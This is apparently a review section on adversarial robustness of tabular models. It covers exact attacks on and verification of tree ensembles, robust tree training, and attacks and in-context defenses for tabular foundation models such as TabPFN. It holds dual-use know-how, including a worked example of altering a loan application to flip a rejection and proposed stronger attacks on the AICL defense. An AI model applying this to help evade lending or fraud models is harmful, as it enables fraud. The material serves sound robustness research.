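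A model whose output is flat between thresholds can still be fooled by a small change, because a row can lie one dollar from a threshold. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) compared seven classifiers of handwritten digits. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25 percent of clean images, but they were the easiest to fool under every measure of change size the paper used.

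### Three small trees

Suppose the lender switches to three small trees and rejects an application when their outputs add up to more than zero. The third tree is the kind that boosting adds to correct the errors of earlier trees.

| Tree | Leaves |
|---|---|
| Amount tree | Amount below $9,900: −1. Otherwise: +2 |
| Income tree | Income below $48,500: +3. Otherwise: −1 |
| Correction tree | Income below $48,500: −1. Otherwise, amount below $9,700: −1. Otherwise: +3 |

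The applicant asks for $10,000 and reports an income of $48,200. Her total is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, so the lender turns her down. The thresholds divide amounts into three ranges and incomes into two, which leaves only six cases:

| Amount | Income below $48,500 | Income $48,500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| $9,900 or more | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 |
| $9,700 to $9,899 | −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 | −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 |
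| Below $9,700 | −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |

Only the last case gets her the loan. With a budget of 5 percent per column, she can reach it by asking for $9,699 and reporting $48,500. With a budget of 2 percent, she can't ask for less than $9,800, which proves that no allowed change works, including changes that no attack has tried.

### The search as an integer program

An ensemble of 1,000 trees has too many cases to list, so Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a minimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. For the lender, let p = 1 if the amount is below $9,700, q = 1 if it is below $9,900, and r = 1 if the income is below $48,500. An amount below $9,700 is also below $9,900, so p ≤ q.

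Each leaf also gets a variable, which equals 1 if the row ends there. With a, b and c for the leaves of the amount, income and correction trees, in the order of the table, the constraints are

a₁ + a₂ = 1, a₁ = q

b₁ + b₂ = 1, b₁ = r

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1, c₁ = r, c₂ ≤ p ≤ 1 − c₃

and the lender approves the loan if

−a₁ + 2a₂ + 3b₁ − b₂ − c₁ − c₂ + 3c₃ ≤ 0.

Getting the amount below $9,900 takes a change of about 1 percent, and getting it below $9,700 takes about 3 percent. Raising the income to $48,500 takes about 0.6 percent. If d is the largest change in any column, then

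q + 2p ≤ d and 0.6(1 − r) ≤ d.

The solver minimizes d and finds p = q = 1, r = 0 and d = 3. It can discard whole groups of combinations without trying each one, once it has shown that none of them gives a smaller d.

Kantchelian and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. A single tree is easy to test, since a tester only has to check which leaves the row can reach.

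### Choosing splits for the worst case

Ordinary training picks the split that best separates the classes, regardless of how close the rows are to the threshold. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) score each split after an attacker has moved the nearby rows across it. In their ten-point example, one split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can move any point across it and so reduce its accuracy to zero. Another split keeps seven points correct under any allowed change.

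A common score for splits is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares on one side, averaged over both sides by size. Zero means that the split separates the classes perfectly. Take 40 borrowers who repaid and 40 who defaulted, and let only the defaulters cheat:

| Left side | Right side | Defaulters who can cross | Clean impurity | Worst impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
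| 40 repaid | 40 defaulted | 20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 36 repaid | 40 defaulted, 4 repaid | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training takes the split in the top row, and robust training takes the one below it.

Finding the worst set of rows to move can be slow. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check just four arrangements: no row moves, all the nearby rows go left, all go right, or they swap sides. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found a formula instead. Let L₀ and R₀ be the repaid loans on each side, L₁ and R₁ the defaulters who can't cross, and I₁ the defaulters who can. The attacker does most damage by putting

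x = (L₀R₁ + L₀I₁ − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

of the movable defaulters on the left. For the top row this gives (800 + 800) / 40 = 40. Only 20 can cross, so all 20 do.

The GROOT algorithm also allows a more realistic threat model than the same budget for every column. A developer can freeze a column, let its values move in only one direction, or assume that only one class attacks. A lender could freeze the late-payments column and assume that good borrowers don't try to look worse.

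Robust trees are arguably a defense designed specifically for tabular data. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) say in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that their methods are primarily suitable for such data. Dyrmishi and colleagues call constraint augmentation, the XOR columns described earlier, the only defense of this kind. That holds for the attack papers they reviewed, but their selection rules excluded papers mainly about defenses.

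### A faster certificate

Andriushchenko and Hein avoid the solver by finding the worst leaf of each tree separately. If fₜ is the output of tree t, then

min over δ of Σ fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σ min over δ of fₜ(x + δ).

If the right-hand side is above zero, the lender's rejection is certain to stand. Computing it takes one pass through the leaves.

The bound can fail to prove something true. With the 2 percent budget, each of the lender's three trees has a reachable leaf worth −1, so the bound is −3. This doesn't prove that the applicant can't get the loan, although the six cases show it. The bound combines an income above $48,500 in the income tree with one below $48,500 in the correction tree, and no single application can have both. When each tree has only one condition, the tester can compute the exact worst case by finding the worst value of each column separately and adding up the results.

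Andriushchenko and Hein build each new tree to improve the bound. They tested this on cod-rna, a dataset of RNA sequences with eight features, and let each feature change by up to 0.025 of its range. In percent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Proved by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.6 | 62.4 | 52.9 |
| Adversarial training | 89.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 89.8 | 75.8 | Not given |
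| Andriushchenko and Hein | 93.1 | 78.7 | 78.6 |

The bound is loose for the standard model but almost exact for the model trained using the bound. A developer who trains this way can therefore rely on the bound instead of running the solver, with very little loss of precision.

### A test on payment fraud

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran most of these methods on IEEE-CIS, the online payment data that *FraudBench* also uses. They limited the data to 10,000 payments, kept a fifth for testing, and used a solver to check whether any allowed change would flip the model's answer. Each column could change by at most 0.000152. If that is a share of the column's range, it would be $1.52 for a column with a range of $10,000. These are medians over the repetitions:

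| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Forest, Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Boosted trees, Andriushchenko and Hein | 0.78 | 0.78 | 47 min |

The GROOT forest kept nearly all of its accuracy, and a weak attack can't be the reason. There are still two reasons for caution.

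Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models gained robustness by mostly predicting the majority class. Their results table doesn't give the share of frauds that each model caught, so readers can't rule this out for the robust models either.

The budget is also odd. Gerlach and colleagues chose it to reduce an ordinary forest's accuracy by about 10 percent, but this forest lost 87 percent, and they don't explain the gap. A column of whole numbers, such as a count of payments, might explain it. Trees usually put the threshold halfway between two values, say at 3.5. Once the budget reaches half a unit, every row with a count of 3 or 4 can cross the threshold. If this is what happened, the 0.10 is exact, but only for an attack that uses fractional payment counts, which real data can't contain.

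### What is left for an adaptive attacker

Nothing is left within the stated threat model. An attacker who knows how the developer trained the trees still has to choose a change from the allowed set, and the solver has already covered that whole set. Re-running an exact attack on a defended ensemble is therefore as good as an adaptive test. In the notation from the start,

proved accuracy ≤ RA* ≤ RA_A,

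and an exact attack gives RA* itself.

Chen and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They measured the average change needed to fool a model on cod-rna, once with a black-box search and once with the exact method:

| Attack | Standard trees | Robust trees | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | 0.053 | 0.062 | 16% |
| Exact | 0.034 | 0.054 | 59% |

The black-box search made both models look more robust than they were and made the defense look less useful than it was.

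An exact result, however, applies only to the distance measure used to compute it. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model on more than 11 million adversarial images, each with at most 28 altered pixels. The model became much harder to fool by altering a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the undefended model on all three of their other distance measures.

### When the solver runs out of time

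The solver was still running on that hardened model after a day. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore reported the best attack the solver had found within an hour, so this part of their test is an ordinary attack rather than the computed worst case. On the fraud data and other datasets, Gerlach and colleagues found that solving time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees.

A tester can report unsolved rows honestly by counting them first as not robust and then as robust, which gives a range for robust accuracy. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) did this for a model that detects web spam from 254 features, with a limit of ten seconds per row. At the largest attack budget, the model's robust accuracy was somewhere between 0.61 and 0.98, a range too wide to be of much use.

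Another option is to train trees that are easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same column must be more than twice the budget apart. A change to one column can then cross thresholds in only one tree. The worst change for one tree therefore never conflicts with the worst change for another, and adding up the trees' worst leaves gives the exact worst case. The lender's trees break this rule because the income tree and the correction tree both split at $48,500.

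Calzavara and colleagues extended the idea to boosted trees. On the spam data, their model had an exact robust accuracy of 0.96 at the same budget, and its clean accuracy matched the ordinary model's 0.99. When they trained it for an attacker who can change up to three columns by any amount, clean accuracy fell to 0.96 and robust accuracy to 0.79. That attacker may be closer to a real fraudster, who can replace a few fields completely but can't change the rest.

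Checking test rows one at a time also doesn't show how the model treats rows outside the test set. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) instead counts the regions of the input space where a small change to chosen features flips the model's prediction.

### Rules, costs and the rest of the system

Most of these proofs treat columns as independent numbers, each with its own limit on how much it can change. If the limits allow impossible rows, the true robust accuracy is higher than the computed one. If they are too small, the proof omits changes that a real attacker could make. For example, a proof that covers changes of up to $1.52 is of little use against a fraudster who can cut a purchase in half.

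Many table rules can be written as constraints in the integer program. For example, Kantchelian and colleagues show how to require that exactly one option in a category is active. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies a related solver to a model of ground movement in earthquakes that has 100 trees and four inputs. It combines the trees and the limits on the inputs in one formula, and the solver either finds a counterexample or proves that the property being checked holds for every input within those limits.

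The installment formula looks harder because it is nonlinear. But for a fixed interest rate and term, the installment is just a constant times the amount. At 12 percent over 36 months,

I ≈ 0.0332 × L,

which a linear solver can handle. A tester could repeat the search for each term the lender offers. Nobody seems to have published a certificate for a rule set as large as the ones in the loan or botnet data, though.

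*Treant* (2019) also accounts for the attacker's costs. It trains trees against an attacker who has a total budget and a set of rules, each with a cost, much like the price list in the Feedzai study. But it is slow. In Gerlach and colleagues' experiments, it couldn't finish on the fraud data within 48 hours.

A proof about the trees may not cover the preprocessing that comes before them. Suppose the lender first rounds incomes to the nearest $1,000. Raising an income from $48,499 to $48,500 then raises the model's input from $48,000 to $49,000, or about 2.1 percent. A proof that covers changes of up to 2 percent doesn't apply, even though the applicant changed her income by only a dollar. The tester can fix this by rewriting each threshold in terms of the applicant's reported income and running the solver on the rewritten trees.

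Adding a detector to a classifier that is already proved robust can't help an attacker, because the detector only rejects more rows. If the classifier isn't robust and the lender relies on the detector, the proof has to include both. This looks feasible for some detectors, such as the isolation forest that Itzhakev and colleagues used, which is itself a set of trees. Its score depends on the sum of the depths at which a row ends in those trees, so requiring that it raise no alarm would add one linear constraint. On ensembles small enough to solve, that would give an exact version of the adaptive test that tabular detectors seem to lack.

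## Tabular foundation models and defenses placed in the context

The exact methods for trees don't extend to large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, so tests of large transformers still rely on attacks. Transformers have recently overtaken boosted trees on many tabular benchmarks. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are transformers that can classify rows from a new table without being trained on it. This lets a defender try to protect the model by changing the data it receives instead of its weights.

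### Predicting from labeled rows

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents TabPFNv2, the second version of TabPFN, which was trained to fill in hidden labels in about 100 million synthetic tables. A lender, for example, gives it a new application along with past loans and their outcomes, which are called the context. The network predicts the new loan's outcome in one pass, without changing its weights. The model in *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) first compresses each row into a list of numbers, then adds the known labels to the context rows and compares the new row with them.

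Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the context rows. In the newest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the final step is such a vote by design:

p(x) = Σ αₙ(x) yₙ

For a lender, yₙ is 1 if past loan n defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The weight αₙ(x) depends on how closely the network matches that loan to application x, and the weights add up to 1.

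Suppose only two past loans matter for the applicant from the first example. Loan A defaulted and loan B was repaid:

| Application | Weight on A | Weight on B | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| $9,800 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| $9,800, after the lender alters A | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

In the last row, the lender has changed loan A in the context to look like an altered application, but kept its "defaulted" label. The smaller request now resembles a known default, so the lender turns it down.

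### Attacks on test rows

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025; accepted at the security conference SaTML 2026) tested both the weakness and this kind of defense. The attacker knows the model's weights and its context but can change only the row being classified. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies a different threat, in which the attacker corrupts the context itself.

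They used the loan, phishing and intensive-care data from *TabularBench*, with at most 10,000 context rows. The attacks were CAPGD and CAA, which adds an evolutionary search, with a straight-line budget of 0.5. As in the earlier tests, robust accuracy covers only the class under attack, such as bad loans. These are the scores before and after CAA, in percent:

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
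|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

In tests by Djilani and colleagues, foundation models were significantly more vulnerable than STG but did about as well as XGBoost. These results only partly support their conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialized ones. An attacker may not need the model's weights, since *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports a 96.84 percent success rate against TabPFN for an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

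Djilani and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made against one model work on others. On the intensive-care data, examples made against TabICL cut XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4 to 56.7 percent, more than examples made against any other model except XGBoost itself. An attacker can therefore get a useful substitute model without training one.

In two cases, adversarial examples made against another model lowered TabICL's robust accuracy more than attacking TabICL directly with CAA. On the phishing dataset, examples made against RLN, an ordinary neural network, left TabICL with 17.5 percent robust accuracy, while the direct attack left 20.3 percent. On the loan dataset, examples made against VIME left 8.8 percent, while the direct attack left 10.1 percent. An attack with full knowledge of its target shouldn't do worse than examples made for another model, so CAA must have missed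 some adversarial examples even with no defense in place.

### Adversarial in-context learning

The defense is called adversarial in-context learning (AICL). It aims to solve the same min-max problem as adversarial training, but over the context:

min_δ* E[ max_δ L(h(x + δ | X + δ*, Y), y) ]

Here X and Y are the context rows and their labels, δ* is the defender's change to those rows, and δ is the attacker's change to the new row x. In practice, AICL works like this:

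1. Shuffle the context and divide it into five parts.
2. Treat one part as new applications and the other four as the context.
3. Attack the rows in that part, starting from their clean versions, with a budget of 0.3.
4. Put the altered rows back into the context with their correct labels.
5. Do the same for the other parts, then reshuffle and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

Starting from the clean rows each time stops the changes from accumulating beyond the budget. A developer can also exempt some rows.

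None of these steps checks whether the new context is more robust. Djilani and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, but the proof assumes that each replacement lowers the expected loss under attack. They sensibly suggest adding a step to undo any replacement that doesn't.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models' weights on adversarial examples. These are the robust accuracies under CAA when both defenses used CAA to make their examples:

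| Model and data | No defense | Fine-tuned weights | AICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

The published precision and recall imply that AICL raised TabPFNv2's false-alarm rate on loans only from about 29 to 30 percent. On the other data, the rate rose by two points at most. The gains therefore don't come from flagging everything, which had inflated some of the scores for adversarially trained networks.

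Some ordinary networks still do much better with adversarial training, including TabTransformer on the loans and RLN on intensive care.

### A re-run test with a visible weak spot

Djilani and colleagues used a re-run test, meaning they ran the attacks again on the defended models. They list 60 hours of GPU time for the defense results, while replaying saved examples between models took almost none. They kept the attacks' default settings and did not adapt the attacks to AICL.

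As with adversarial training, that isn't necessarily a problem, because both attacks work directly on the model with its defended context, but they need to be strong enough to test the defense.

The results suggest that a context built with CAPGD, the weaker attack, may not protect a model against CAA. On phishing, TabPFNv2 with such a context had 94.7 percent robust accuracy under CAPGD but 25.9 percent under CAA, almost the same as with no defense. On a fourth dataset, of homeowners' credit histories, the figures were 67.9 and 7.4 percent.

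The contexts built with CAA could have the same weakness against an attack stronger than CAA, and no such attack was part of the study. (Djilani and colleagues report that AICL beats fine-tuning in all cases, but with CAPGD as the training attack, fine-tuning did better on phishing, at 31.8 percent.)

The search may also have been too short. The defended results come from 100 generations, without a longer run to check them. On the undefended models, increasing the search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved robust accuracy on phishing. The undefended RLN also looked robust on the botnet data until Simonetto and colleagues extended the same kind of search.

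Gradient-based attacks may also overestimate TabPFNv2's robustness. In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) attacked TabPFNv2 with PGD on breast cancer data. It looked much more robust than two simpler models, logistic regression and a support vector machine, but adversarial examples made against those models fooled TabPFNv2 at comparable rates. The same pattern appeared on a spam dataset, while results on other datasets were mixed. Djilani and colleagues mention that TabPFNv2 was sometimes numerically unstable, and numerical instability also masked the gradient in one of the broken image defenses.

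### Comparing an attack with random noise

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, without using the models' gradients. They trained a small neural network to imitate the victim model's probabilities, ran a version of PGD on the imitation for 50 steps, and used the resulting examples against the victim. None of the three models had a defense. The attack could change every feature and did not enforce the constraints of real traffic.

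Their useful addition is a control. For each budget ε, they also changed every feature by a random amount between −ε and ε, then subtracted the share of predictions that this noise changed:

gap = attack's success rate − noise's success rate

The victim had originally classified all the attacked rows correctly. The largest gap between the attack and noise was 0.543, for TabPFN-2.5 on N-BaIoT at a budget of 0.30, where the attack found directions that noise rarely hits. For TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, the gap was 0.351 at the smallest budget, 0.05, but only 0.006 at the largest, 0.50. The attack still succeeded often at that budget, but noise did nearly as well.

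A gap that small means the model is fragile, because almost any change of that size can fool it. The success rate is then a poor measure of the attack's quality, and a tester who reported only that rate would miss the difference between a clever attack and a fragile model.

The uniform-noise control slightly favors the attack, because PGD can push every feature to the limit of the budget, while uniform noise moves each one only half as far on average. Random changes of exactly +ε or −ε would be a fairer comparison and would probably shrink some of the gaps.

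A similar control would help with AICL. A tester could fill the context with rows randomly altered by the same distance as the adversarial ones, then run CAA again. If robust accuracy rose almost as much, the benefit would come from more varied rows, and the defender could skip the compute-heavy attacks. Djilani and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### What an adaptive test of AICL would involve

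As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of AICL. Nassiri and colleagues cite the defense but don't test it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyzes a different defense theoretically, using a simplified model. In that defense, adversarial training happens once, during pretraining, and the context stays clean.

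The easiest first step is to replay saved examples on the defended models, which would take very little computing. Examples made against VIME and RLN sometimes beat the direct attack on the undefended models. If they also succeeded on the defended ones, that would show that CAA's figures are too high.

For a white-box attack, the tester should compute gradients with the exact defended rows in the context. In a model that works by voting, the gradient is

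∇p(x) = Σ yₙ ∇αₙ(x),

so each altered row affects the direction of the attack through its weight. This gradient can become very small. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns similarity scores into shares, and a weight α changes with its own score at a rate of α(1 − α). That is 0.25 when α is 0.5, but 0.07 when α is 0.925, the average that Biloš and colleagues measured for the largest weight in TabPFNv2's key layer. The tester could avoid the problem by working with the scores before the softmax, raising those of repaid loans and lowering those of defaults.

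An attack on TabICL needs a different objective. Biloš and colleagues found that TabICL's second version acts as if it averages the context rows of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. An attack could therefore move the loan application's internal representation toward the average for repaid loans.

The starting point also matters, because AICL fills the context with examples that CAA found from the original rows, and an attack that starts from those rows may keep landing near the same examples. The tester could also start from a real repaid loan and move it toward the application until it fits the budget, repairing the installment along the way. The evolutionary search should run until more generations make no difference. A full CAA attack took Djilani and colleagues about an hour per model, nearly all of it on the search, so ten times as many generations would take nine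 or ten hours.

An attacker who can't see the context has to estimate it. Djilani and colleagues tried this without a defense, by attacking a copy of TabPFNv2 with a different context and replaying the results:

| What the attacker has | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context | 9.2% | 30.8% |
| A new sample from the same data | 32.6% | 35.4% |
| A tenth of the context | 46.0% | 36.9% |

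Keeping the context secret protected the loan model somewhat but hardly protected the intensive care model. Against AICL, the attacker should also run the public defense code on the substitute context before attacking it. A context is easier to replace than the XOR columns because the lender doesn't have to retrain anything, but a new context drawn from the same customers may have many of the same weaknesses.

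If the lender draws a new context for each application, the attack has to work on contexts the attacker hasn't seen. As with the randomized image defenses, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws, and should run AICL on each context if the lender does.

Some averaging is necessary even with a fixed context, because TabPFN normally combines predictions from several copies of the table with the columns reordered or rescaled. Djilani and colleagues used one copy instead of the default four to control the experiment better, so their results may not carry over exactly to the default setup. Testing that setup would require attacking all the copies together, including the rescaling.
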